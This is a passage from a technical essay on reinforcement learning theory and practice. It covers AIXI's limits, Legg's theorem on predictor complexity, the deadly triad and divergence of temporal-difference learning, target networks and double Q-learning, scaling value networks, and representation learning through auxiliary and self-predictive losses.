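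The choice of universal machine does limited harm to prediction. If one machine needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to imitate another, the limit on mistakes rises by at most 1,000. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that agents that act have no such guarantee. They constructed universal machines on which the shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI keeps following that policy, even a very poor one, as long as it earns some reward, and so never gets evidence against those worlds.

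Leike and Hutter also undermined an earlier argument for AIXI. Hutter had proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In 2015, he and Leike proved that every policy has this property when the comparison covers all computable environments, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. They also found that the Legg-Hutter score depends heavily on the choice of machine, so much of a short agent's ability may come from a well-chosen language.

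Even on a reasonable machine, AIXI may not explore enough. Laurent Orseau proved that there are environments in which it never learns to act optimally, however long it runs. This can happen in the left-or-right example if the program in which going right gives a reward of 3 has 20 bits instead of 12, and the agent always looks ten steps ahead. The probability of that program is then about 1 in 1,025. Testing it by going right would lose about 1 unit of reward if it is wrong and gain 20 if it is correct. The expected gain is only about 0.02, so the agent never goes right. Going left gives it no new information, because both programs produce the same result there. If the 20-bit program is correct, the agent will always receive a third of the reward it could get.

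In 2016 Leike, Orseau, Hutter and Lattimore proved that an old method called Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks one possible environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that one were real. Then it picks again. In the example, it would pick the 20-bit program about once in 1,025 draws. It would then go right and discover the larger reward. Its expected performance approaches the optimum in the long run, but the guarantee doesn't limit how much reward it loses along the way. To limit that loss, Leike and colleagues had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which is false in Hutter's pair of worlds.

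### A computable version and its price

AIXI is uncomputable because its sum includes programs that may run forever without producing their next output, and no general test can tell these from programs that are merely slow. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, compares only agent programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t computing steps per action. It works as follows:

1. Before it acts, it generates every possible proof up to some chosen length. It keeps the agent programs that have a proof that they never overestimate their future reward.
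2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. At each step it runs every remaining program for up to t computing steps. Each program proposes an action and claims a certain future reward.
4. It takes the action with the highest claim.

Without the proofs, a useless program could win every time by claiming an enormous reward.

Hutter proves that AIXItl can always claim at least as much reward as any program within length limit l and time limit t whose claims have a short enough proof. AIXItl's own length depends only on the logarithm of l, t and the proof length, so doubling l adds a few bits at most. If a million-line program for general intelligence exists and someone could prove its claims, a far shorter program would match it by this measure. This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that a short program could be enough. Hutter admits that a program might act well but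 be unable to justify its actions within the time allowed.

AIXItl takes on the order of t·2ˡ computing steps for each action. For l = 1,000 bits, which is 125 characters or about three lines of code, that is about 10³⁰¹ times t. A computer that had performed 10¹⁸ steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10³⁵ steps. Ten lines of 40 characters, roughly the size of Q-learning, are 3,200 bits, which raises the factor to about 10⁹⁶³. Checking the proofs at the start takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

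Hutter therefore disagrees in theory with researchers who think that intelligence cannot be condensed into a few formulas, but he agrees that in practice designers should supply special-purpose methods from the beginning to reduce the computation. He also suggests that evolution may have stored the results of an enormous computation in our genes, and that a short program might take too long to repeat that computation.

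### Legg's theorem

AIXItl competes only with programs that run within a time limit. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks how short a computable predictor can be with no limit on time, memory or data. Such a predictor reads the bits so far and always produces a guess for the next one. It *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Legg first proves that every such predictor fails on some sequence. Take any predictor p and build a sequence in this way:

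1. Ask p for its first guess, before it has seen anything, and write down the opposite bit.
2. Show p that bit, ask for its next guess, and again write down the opposite.
3. Continue forever.

The predictor gets every bit wrong. For example, suppose p guesses 0 first and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat. The procedure produces 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, a very simple sequence that p never learns. Random guessing doesn't help much, because the procedure can output whichever bit p is less likely to guess, so p does no better than a coin toss.

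The program that generates this sequence consists of p plus a few extra instructions. So the complexity of the sequence is at most the complexity of p plus a small constant c.

To prove the theorem, suppose a predictor p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It doesn't learn the sequence built to defeat it, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. The sequence's complexity is also at most K(p) + c, so K(p) must be greater than n − c. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be about n or more.

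Legg also shows that about n bits are enough. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and copies one that agrees with the sequence so far. To avoid waiting forever for programs that have stalled, it needs the number of programs that never stall, which its designer must build in. That number takes about n bits to write down, and the predictor can't learn it from the sequence.

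Legg extends these results to reinforcement learning, because an agent that chooses actions for their future rewards has to predict those rewards. He concludes that very powerful learning agents must be complex. He also proves that beyond a certain n, a given system of mathematical axioms can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. He estimates this limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable axiom systems. Designers who want more generality than that would have to rely on experiments.

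### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem does not rule out a short program for general intelligence. A program of 30,000 lines, which is in the range of Carmack's estimate, is about 9.6 million bits long. The theorem implies only that a program of that size cannot learn every sequence with a complexity much above 9.6 million bits. Nobody has shown that general intelligence requires anything like that ability, and people certainly don't have it.

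The word "every" also includes sequences designed to defeat this particular predictor. A predictor that fails on those can still learn sequences far more complex than itself. Legg's example is an arbitrarily complex string followed by endless zeros, which the rule "always guess 0" eventually gets right. A more useful example is a short program that looks for repetition, which can learn a random million-bit block that repeats forever. In both cases the complexity comes from the data, much as a child learns things from experience that her genome doesn't encode.

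Legg also proves that a single predictor of fixed size can learn every sequence for which some program computes the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. This covers practically any sequence that a physical computer could generate, since the limit is already about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps at the 300th bit. Only sequences that are almost impossible to compute therefore require a long predictor. This explains how AIXItl can be so short without contradicting Legg's theorem.

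But the fixed-size predictor also needs an impractical amount of computing time. To predict the next bit after seeing 100 bits, it runs about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. A predictor that is fast enough to use is vulnerable again, because an opponent with a copy of it can generate its worst sequence with little more computation than running it takes. This could matter in computer security or in a game against someone who has the agent's code. But the theorem is a weak objection for most of the world, because things like weather and chemistry don't adapt to defeat a particular learner.

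The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, show that no predictor beats any other on average if all sequences of a given length are equally likely. After 0, 1, the possible three-bit sequences are 010 and 011, so any guess is right half the time. Solomonoff's predictor escapes this result because it gives simple sequences more weight. Any general learner needs some assumption of this kind, but the assumption can be short. "Prefer short programs" takes hardly any code, and it works as long as the world contains simple patterns. It may not work fast enough, however, and more specific assumptions can save a great deal of data and computing time.

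### A small AIXI that ran

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter and David Silver, built an approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. It started each task without knowing the rules and learned only from observations and rewards. It learned to navigate small mazes, to play noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker, and to exploit a predictable opponent at rock-paper-scissors. In most of the smaller tasks it came close to the best possible play. In a version of Pac-Man where it could sense only its immediate surroundings and ghosts in its line of sight, it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It hadn't learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when Pac-Man can eat them.

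To make this possible, Veness and colleagues had to replace the two impossible parts of the equation. Their agent used *context trees* in place of all programs. These trees predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and an efficient algorithm can average over every such tree up to a chosen depth. But the trees can't use anything that happened before that limit, and they can't represent most of the patterns that a general program can. The agent also used Monte Carlo tree search to sample some possible futures instead of summing over all of them.

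They also added random actions for exploration. For each task, they chose how to encode the observations as bits, how much history the trees could use, how far ahead to plan and how many futures to sample. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that one compact learner can handle a variety of small worlds once people have chosen a suitable class of models and a few settings. Genewein and colleagues write that practical algorithms that scale up remain elusive.

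### AIXI and today's language models

Researchers now use AIXI mainly as a reference point. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the upper end of a scale of intelligence and place human-level AI and superintelligence below it. They acknowledge that modern AI didn't develop mainly from this theory.

Genewein and colleagues do see a connection with pretraining. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct piece. If that probability was 1/4, the penalty is 2 bits. The sum of these penalties is the length to which the model could compress the text, which also limits the mistakes of Solomonoff's predictor. They therefore describe pretraining on internet text as a limited approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit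 planning on top of the predictor. They call it an open question how closely current AI agents match this design, and say that their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

Genewein and colleagues argue that because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no experience, it should be compared with a language model's network design and training procedure, before any training. The fair comparison for a trained model would be AIXI after it had seen the same data. This supports those who count only the training procedure as the program and treat the data as experience, although AIXI's guarantees cover a much wider range of worlds than people have written about.

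The theory also leaves out the physical agent. AIXI considers only computable worlds but isn't computable itself, so it can't reason about itself as part of its environment. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension that addresses this problem. Ordinary robots face a simpler version of it. Hutter notes that a robot that starts with no knowledge, like the newborn gazelle among lions, may drain its battery before it learns that the battery matters.

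More computing power alone won't turn these ideas into a working agent. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails on chess and almost every other problem beyond toy examples. They attribute progress to methods that shrink the search, such as better built-in assumptions, partial models of the world and learned estimates of value.

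## Function approximation: replacing the table with a neural network

A table of values is nearly useless to an agent that sees images, because it rarely sees the same image twice. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 10³⁰. The deep Q-network (DQN), DeepMind's Atari-playing program, took four frames at a time as input, each with 84 × 84 pixels in up to 256 shades of grey, which allows about 10⁶⁷⁹⁷⁰ different inputs. Most of them are static that no game would show, but the rest are still far too many to visit. Long histories cause the same problem. An agent that sees one of four signs at each step and has to remember the last 50 faces 4⁵⁰ possible histories, also about 10³⁰.

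DQN replaced the table with a neural network of about 1.7 million weights, which all states share. A random walk along 1,000 positions shows a benefit and a drawback of sharing. The agent starts in the middle and jumps up to 100 positions left or right at random, with a reward of −1 for falling off the left end and +1 for falling off the right. The true values rise almost in a straight line from left to right. If the agent stores one value for each block of 100 positions, it needs only 10 numbers, and each visit updates the estimate for all 100 positions in a block. But the true values differ by about 0.2 across a block, so the estimates are off by about 0.1 at its edges.

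When a network has fewer weights than there are states, improving the estimate for one state usually makes the estimates for others worse. The states that appear most often in the training data tend to get the most accurate estimates. This causes serious problems when the data don't come from the agent's current policy.

The designer also has to decide how learning about one state changes the agent's estimates for other states. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the paper that introduced DQN, notes that most earlier successes with images or speech relied on hand-crafted *features*. A feature is a number that describes the state, such as the distance to the nearest ghost in Pac-Man. A *linear* value function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. DQN learned its features from the pixels, and the 2015 version played 49 games with the same network design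 and settings. The whole program was therefore much shorter than one with separate hand-crafted features for every game.

### The semi-gradient update

Write v(s,w) for the estimated value of state s, where w stands for all the weights. If the agent knew the true value U, it could reduce the squared error ½[U − v(s,w)]² by gradient descent:

w ← w + α[U − v(s,w)] ∇v(s,w)

The agent doesn't know U, so it substitutes the usual temporal-difference target:

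w ← w + α[r + γv(s′,w) − v(s,w)] ∇v(s,w)

With a table, ∇v is 1 for the current state's entry and 0 for all others, so the update reduces to the tabular rule. Q-learning with a network uses the same form of update, but replaces v(s,w) with Q(s,a,w) and uses the largest Q-value in the next state to compute the target.

The target now depends on w as well. Gradient descent on the squared TD error would have to take this into account:

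w ← w + α[r + γv(s′,w) − v(s,w)] [∇v(s,w) − γ∇v(s′,w)]

The usual rule leaves out the last term, so researchers call it a *semi-gradient* update. It moves the estimate towards the target as if the target were fixed, although the same step also moves the target.

The update isn't gradient descent on any other fixed loss either. Suppose an agent in the corridor always moves right and updates cells 2 and 3 equally often. The value w₂ changes in proportion to 0.9w₃ − w₂, and w₃ changes in proportion to 1 − w₃. If both changes were downhill steps on a single smooth loss, the effect of w₃ on the change in w₂ would equal the effect of w₂ on the change in w₃, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. But the first effect is 0.9 and the second is 0. The values in a table still converge because each round of updates shrinks the largest error, but that argument no longer works when the weights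 are shared.

In 1995, Leemon Baird proposed using the full gradient. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that his *residual gradient* method is sure to converge, but to a different solution. For example, suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, then B pays 1 and C pays 0, with no discounting. The true values are 0.5, 1 and 0. The values that minimise the squared TD errors are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, because moving the values of B and C towards A's reduces the errors on the step from A. Baird's method can avoid this mistake by drawing two independent next states from the same state. A simulator can do that, but a robot in the real world can't return to exactly the same state to draw a second sample.

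### How a value can grow without limit

A two-state example from John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy shows how badly the semi-gradient update can fail. The agent estimates the values of the two states as w and 2w, where w is its only weight. The first state always leads to the second and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0, and the agent could represent them exactly with w = 0.

Suppose the agent only ever updates on the move from the first state to the second. The TD error is 0 + γ(2w) − w, and ∇v for the first state is 1, so the update is

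w ← [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098. If w starts at 1, the first state seems undervalued because it leads to a state with an estimated value of 2. The agent raises w to 1.098, but this also raises the second estimate to 2.196 and widens the gap. After 50 updates w is about 107, and after 100 it is about 11,500. A smaller step size only slows this growth, because w grows for any γ above 0.5.

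A complete example also needs a transition from the second state. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the second state of a similar example always leads back to itself. An update there has a TD error of 0.99 × 2w − 2w = −0.02w and a gradient of 2, so with a step size of 0.1 it multiplies w by 0.996. An agent that learns only from its own path leaves the first state once and then stays in the second, so w gradually shrinks toward 0. But if the training data contain both transitions equally often, each pair of updates multiplies w by about 1.094, and w grows without bound, because it takes about 24 updates in the second state to undo one in the first.

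The *deadly triad* is the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data that makes this divergence possible. The data here are off-policy because they contain the first state much more often than the agent would visit it. Baird had already found a six-state world in which Q-learning with a linear function diverges for the same reason. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that whenever the sampling proportions differ from those of the agent's own path, the estimates diverge for some world with that path's proportions and some set of features.

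### Giving up one part of the triad

In a table, the two states would have separate entries. The first would rise from 1 towards 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and stop there until the agent corrected the second. But a table can't hold an entry for every possible image or long history.

Without bootstrapping, the agent would wait to see the actual return, which is 0, and each update would multiply w by 0.9. The drawback is that actual returns can be noisy. If each of the next 100 rewards is +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin, their sum has a standard deviation of 10, compared with 1 for a single reward, so the agent would need about 100 times as many samples to average the sum equally precisely. Bootstrapping replaces most of that noise with the error in the next estimate, which can also be large. For linear functions and on-policy data, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that full bootstrapping ends up with at most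 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest possible error, or 100 times when γ = 0.99. They also note that some bootstrapping has made learning considerably faster in many experiments since 1988.

Another option is for an agent to learn only from experience generated by its current policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses this to explain why TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, succeeded with a neural network and bootstrapping. TD-Gammon learned from games it played against itself, using the policy it was evaluating. But an agent that follows this rule strictly has to throw away its experience whenever its policy changes. It also can't learn from a recording of someone else, or learn about several policies from one stream of experience.

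The survey's claim that any two parts of the triad are safe together is too strong for neural networks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a smooth non-linear function for which bootstrapping diverges even with on-policy data. They called the function somewhat contrived and left open whether the same could happen with an ordinary network.

In real agents each part is a matter of degree. Josiah Hanna, who teaches reinforcement learning at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lists ways to weaken each one. An agent can add up several real rewards before it bootstraps, use a larger network that confuses fewer states, or control which old experiences it learns from. He draws on a 2018 study by Hado van Hasselt and colleagues, who trained many variants of DQN on Atari games. The variants' value estimates didn't grow without bound, but they often exceeded the largest possible return. The two-state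 example therefore shows what can go wrong but is a poor guide to how often it will.

### Target networks and overestimation

The 2015 version of DQN weakened the feedback with a *target network*. The agent keeps a copy of its network, uses the copy to compute the targets, and refreshes it from the main network every 10,000 updates. Between refreshes the targets come from a fixed function, so training is much like ordinary supervised learning. DeepMind tested DQN with and without the target network, using a *replay buffer* (a store of past experience) in both cases. The target network raised the score from about 241 to 317 on Breakout and from about 823 to 2,894 on Seaquest.

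In the two-state example, a target network only slows the growth of w. If the agent refreshes the copy every 10 updates, w grows about 140-fold in 100 updates instead of 11,500-fold. If it refreshes the copy every 100 updates, w roughly doubles with each refresh. The delay also slows useful learning. In a corridor of 100 cells, the reward's effect on the value estimates would move back one cell per refresh, so at DQN's refresh rate it would take about a million updates to reach the start.

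Q-learning also tends to overestimate values, even when it doesn't diverge, because its target uses the largest of several estimates, which is often too high by chance. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so its average is 0.5. Bootstrapping passes this error back to earlier states. If every step adds the same bias, the total reaches 49.5 with γ = 0.99.

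*Double Q-learning*, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, uses one estimate to choose the best action and a separate one to score it. In the example, the second estimate's errors are independent of the first's, so its score for the chosen action averages 0, which is correct. Van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver adapted the idea to DQN by choosing with the main network and scoring with the target network, which takes little extra code. The median score over 49 games rose from about 94% to 115% of a human tester's. Many later agents for robot control take the lower of two estimates, which can replace overestimation with underestimation. In the example, the lower of two independent estimates for one action averages −0.5.

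Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives a chapter to DQN's successors, which changed the network, the targets, the replay buffer and the exploration method. The chapter ends with Rainbow, an agent that combines several of these improvements. Rainbow's central learning rule still fits on one line, but the program around it is noticeably longer.

### Changing the algorithm so that it converges

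*Gradient-TD* methods, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2008, follow the true gradient of a different error. They measure only the part of the TD error that the features could correct. For a linear function with features x in the current state and x′ in the next, a version called TDC uses

w ← w + α[δx − γx′(x·h)]

where δ is the TD error. The second set of weights, h, learns to predict δ from the features. In the two-state example, x = 1 and x′ = 2. If h keeps up, it is close to δ, which is 0.98w. The bracket is then 0.98w − 1.98 × 0.98w, or about −0.96w. Each update multiplies w by about 0.904 and the values fall to 0, even though the data are exactly the same.

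TDC needs roughly twice the computation and a second step size. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the original 2008 method slow and TDC nearly as fast as ordinary TD learning. But a method that converges can still give bad estimates for a long time. On a version of Baird's counterexample, the error that TDC measures quickly falls to zero, but the weights are still far from a correct solution after 1,000 steps. Most deep agents still use semi-gradient updates.

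Another approach, *layer normalisation*, limits how far one state's estimated value can grow beyond another's. It rescales the numbers inside a network layer so that they always have the same average and spread. As a rough analogy, suppose the agent rescales both features in the two-state example to 1. Both estimates are then w, the TD error is −0.01w, and w slowly shrinks. The agent can also no longer tell the two states apart, but a real layer has hundreds of numbers, and normalising them removes only their overall level and scale.

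Matteo Gallici and colleagues used layer normalisation in their 2024 algorithm PQN to remove both the target network and the replay buffer. They proved that this kind of normalisation can make TD learning converge even with off-policy data, and reported training up to 50 times faster than with a conventional DQN. PQN is probably the best evidence that some supporting components only compensated for an unstable network. However, its speed comes from running many copies of the environment in parallel, which is easy with Atari but much harder with a robot.

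A penalty on large weights is a cruder way to stabilize learning. In the two-state example, it would have to subtract more than 0.98αw at each update to stop the growth. In a one-weight regression task whose correct answer is 1, a penalty of strength 1 would reduce the estimate to 0.5. The right strength depends on the task, so someone has to tune it.

### Classification instead of regression

Jesse Farebrother and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks should learn values by classification. The designer divides the range of possible values into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. If there are bins at 2 and 3 and the target is 2.3, the simplest method assigns 70% to the first and 30% to the second, so that the average is 2.3. Farebrother and colleagues preferred to spread the probability over several neighbouring bins.

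With a squared error, a target that is off by 100 pushes on the output 100 times as hard as one that is off by 1. With classification, the push on each output is never larger than 1, so a few extreme targets can't disrupt training as much. Farebrother and colleagues found improvements on Atari games, robotic manipulation, chess and the word game Wordle, and larger networks benefited more reliably. However, the designer has to choose the bins before training, and they can't represent values outside their range.

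*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found the opposite in a study of robots that learn many tasks. A pretrained policy proposes 32 actions, and a value network picks the best. Plain regression on TD targets gave the largest and most consistent improvements, while networks that predicted a distribution of returns scaled poorly across tasks. The paper suggests this is because the returns of different tasks are distributed too differently. For example, if one task's returns range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 1,000, evenly spaced bins that cover both will barely distinguish between the first task's returns.

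Rescaling the rewards may solve this. In 2025 Michal Nauman and colleagues trained large value networks by classification on more than 280 tasks, normalising the rewards for each task, and got good results. Both findings can be true if classification helps only when rewards are carefully scaled, but then classification isn't a general-purpose replacement for regression.

### Do larger value networks help?

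Language models improve fairly predictably as they grow, but for a long time value networks did not. A typical agent for simulated robots in 2018 used two hidden layers of 256 units each. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that simply widening or deepening a value network often makes an agent worse. It attributes this to overfitting to past experience, unstable training, and a gradual loss of the network's ability to learn. The training targets come from the network itself, so a larger network can also fit the errors in those targets more closely.

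From 2024, several groups found that the network's design had been a large part of the problem. Nauman and colleagues' BRO gave the *critic*, the value network of an actor-critic agent, about 5 million weights. It used layer normalisation and *residual connections*, which add a block's input to its output so that the block only has to learn a correction. BRO also used strong penalties on the weights, optimistic exploration and many updates per step of experience. In tests on 40 simulated control tasks, it learned nearly optimal behaviour in the dog and humanoid tasks, which earlier agents without a world model had not done.

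SimBa, which Hojoon Lee and colleagues published the same year, is simpler. It rescales the observations using their running average and spread, and combines residual connections with layer normalisation. A standard agent using this network matched or beat the best methods on 51 tasks, with no change to the learning algorithm. Its 2025 successor, SimbaV2, also keeps the weights and internal features at a fixed length, so neither can grow during training. It reported state-of-the-art results on 57 tasks.

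These gains also appear outside the original benchmarks. In the 2026 robot study, replacing a standard critic with BRO's network raised performance by more than 10 percentage points. It also seems to matter which network is enlarged. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) enlarged only the *actor*, the network that chooses actions. Training remained stable, but performance didn't improve much. Nauman and colleagues had also found that enlarging the critic helped more than enlarging the actor. A larger actor can follow the critic's training signal more exactly, but improving that signal takes a better critic.

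The designs don't automatically carry over to other kinds of network. *TQL* (2026) studies *transformers*, the networks behind language models, which weight each part of the input by an attention score. In large value networks, these scores can collapse into a useless pattern. *TQL* proposes a way to prevent this and reports that larger transformers then become useful, but it describes scaling value functions in general as an open question.

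*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning* restricts how a large critic can change. A full update to a layer of 1,024 × 1,024 weights can change about a million numbers independently. A low-rank update is the product of two thin matrices, and at rank 16 it has only about 33,000 adjustable numbers. The paper reports lower training errors and better performance. It also cites work in which randomly removing connections before training helped large networks. Both results suggest that extra size helps only if something keeps the network from fitting its own unreliable targets.

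Most of these fixes take only a few lines of code. A residual connection is a single addition, and software libraries already include layer normalisation. But it took researchers about a decade after DQN to find a combination that works reliably. It is also unclear how far the gains extend to larger networks and other tasks. A critic with 5 million weights is a thousand times smaller than a 5-billion-weight language model, and most of the tests used simulated bodies with precise sensor readings. Much deeper networks have worked when they also learn representations by predicting parts of their own experience.

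### What convergence theory covers

The strongest results are still for linear functions. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD learning converges with probability 1 if the features are fixed and linearly independent, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the data come from a single endless run of the policy being evaluated. The theorem applies to estimating the values of a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps changing its data by improving its policy.

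Recent work relaxes some of these conditions one at a time. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations* proves that TDC converges with off-policy data and *eligibility traces*, and describes this as the first result to cover both together. Eligibility traces are fading records of recently visited states that let one TD error update several of them. The function still has to be linear, and the policy that collects the data has to try every action in every state.

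*Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms* (2026) analyses a shallow network as its number of hidden units grows towards infinity. It derives suitable learning and exploration rates from the proof, which could save some tuning. It also finds a systematic error that persists during training, whereas in ordinary regression the same error soon becomes negligible. The paper leaves deep networks to future work.

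None of these theorems covers an agent like DQN, with a deep network, a changing policy and a store of old data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* cites 2021 experiments in which neural networks showed the same kind of divergence as the two-state example, even after some pretraining of their representations. Someone who writes a short general agent today therefore has to run it to find out whether its value estimates will be stable.

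## Representation and memory: working out what situation the agent is in

Q-learning takes the state as given, but a real agent has to build a representation of it from observations such as camera images or text. An image contains far more detail than the agent needs, like the pattern on the wallpaper, and may leave out something essential, like what is behind a door.

### How much each signal can teach

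The reward from a game that ends in a win or a loss gives the agent at most 1 bit of information, and less when the result is predictable. An agent that wins one game in 100 gets about 0.08 bits per game on average. By contrast, one 84 × 84 frame in 256 shades of grey takes up 56,448 bits before compression, and a game can last thousands of frames. An agent with a network the size of DQN's would have to play at least 1.7 million win-or-lose games to receive one bit of reward information per weight.

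This comparison overstates how much the images offer, because most of a frame's bits describe scenery or repeat the previous frame, while the reward is entirely about the task. But if only one bit in 10,000 were useful, each frame would still offer more than five useful bits, and the agent would get them whether it won or lost. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional view, which it traces to Yann LeCun, that large AI systems should learn mainly by *self-supervision* and use reinforcement learning only for fine-tuning. Self-supervision means learning to predict or match parts of one's own data. Most agents that learn from images now get some of their representation this way.

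### What reward alone can do

In principle, an agent doesn't need any other signal. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging State and History Representations* that an agent that learns the correct values also learns a sufficient representation. If the network gives every action its correct value, any two situations it represents identically must have the same values, so the agent loses nothing by confusing them. DQN learned its features this way, but the 2015 version needed about 38 days' worth of play for each game.

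The problem is worst when rewards are rare, because a network that outputs 0 for every image fits the data perfectly until the agent finds its first reward.

A representation that suffices for one reward can be too narrow for the next. An agent that gets points only for apples has no reason to tell coins from stones. If coins later become valuable, it has to learn to tell them apart.

### Auxiliary tasks

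An *auxiliary task* is an extra learning problem that exists only to improve the representation. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, added such tasks to an actor-critic agent and called the result UNREAL. They tested it in Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes where the agent sees through a first-person camera and collects rewards such as apples. UNREAL learned three extra things:

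- *Pixel control.* The program divides the image into a grid and learns a separate Q-function for each cell, with a reward for changing the pixels there. The loss is the squared TD error over several steps. The agent never acts on these Q-functions, but to learn them its network has to represent how movement changes the view.
- *Reward prediction.* The network looks at three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Half of the examples come from moments with a reward, because otherwise the network could do well by always predicting zero.
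- *Value replay.* The agent trains its value function again on recent experience, using the squared error.

All of these share the layers that process the image, and the agent minimises one sum:

L = L(main task) + λ₁ L(value replay) + λ₂ L(pixel control) + λ₃ L(reward prediction)

UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score in Labyrinth, compared with 54% for the same agent without the extra tasks, and learned about 10 times faster. It also beat a version that learned to reconstruct its input images. The extra tasks need little code, but people had to choose them and set the three weights. Practising changing pixels makes sense in a maze, but would probably teach very little to an agent that reads text.

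### Contrastive learning

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to recognise which things belong together. In CURL, a 2020 method, the program takes two random crops of the same screen image and trains the network to match them. The network turns each crop into a list of numbers, and a score measures how similar two lists are. The loss is

−log( e^(score of the true match) / sum of e^(score) over all candidates )

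With four candidates and equal scores, the true match has a probability of 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If the true match scores 3 points higher than the others, its probability rises to 87% and the loss falls to 0.14. A network that represented every image identically would always have a loss of 1.39, so it must tell images apart to reduce the loss.

This helped reinforcement learning less than it first seemed to. *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2022) compared agents trained with CURL and many other self-supervised losses to agents that only trained on cropped or shifted images. With the same data and the same image changes, the extra losses brought no meaningful improvement, and an automated search for the best combination of losses didn't help either. Shifting an image by a few pixels takes only a few lines of code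 and creates a new training example with the same correct value. Contrastive learning has since worked much better when the network matches situations with their futures instead of matching two crops of one image.

### Predicting the agent's own representation

A network can also learn by predicting how its own representation will change. An encoder φ turns the current observation o into a representation. A second network g takes this and the action a, and predicts the representation of the next observation o′. The loss is

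‖g(φ(o), a) − φ(o′)‖²

Some agents also plan with such predictions, but here the predictions only shape the representation. Because the network doesn't have to predict pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details like leaves moving in the wind.

However, φ can minimize this loss by outputting 0 for everything, which makes the prediction always right but the representation useless. Researchers call this *collapse* and usually avoid it by treating φ(o′) as a fixed target during each update, much as semi-gradient TD learning does, or by computing it with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

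Suppose the agent sees a coin that lands on +1 or −1 at random each step, and represents it as w times what it sees. The next toss is unpredictable, so the best prediction of its representation is 0 and the average loss is w². If training can change the target, it will reduce the loss by shrinking w to 0, which erases the coin from the representation. If training treats the target as fixed, it can only improve the prediction, which is already as good as possible, so w stays where it is.

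*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that fixed targets prevent collapse in an idealised setting, and Ni and colleagues extend the proof to agents that use recent history. Neither proof covers deep networks, but experiments suggest that fixed targets help there too. In tests on four simulated robots, when Ni and colleagues let training change the targets, the 50 numbers in the representation became largely redundant and the agents earned less reward.

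To test how much the prediction loss helps, Ni and colleagues also took an existing agent, removed its reward model and multi-step predictions, and kept a single extra loss. On three of the four robots, this agent learned much more from 500,000 steps than one that learned from reward alone. When they added up to 256 random numbers to the observations, agents that predicted their own representation coped better than agents that predicted the raw observations. In 20 small grid worlds with clean observations and rare rewards, predicting the raw observations worked best and learning from reward alone worked worst. Designers therefore still have to choose a loss to suit the task.

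None of those experiments used camera images. In 2020, Max Schwarzer and colleagues had already used self-prediction on Atari games to raise the median score after two hours of play from about 27% to 42% of a human's. Two hours is far less than 38 days, though their agent also used shifted images and other improvements to DQN.

### Grouping states by their consequences

Another idea is to give two situations similar representations if they lead to similar rewards, whatever they look like. In a world without randomness, the distance between situations x and y under a fixed policy is

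d(x, y) = |difference in reward| + γ d(x′, y′)

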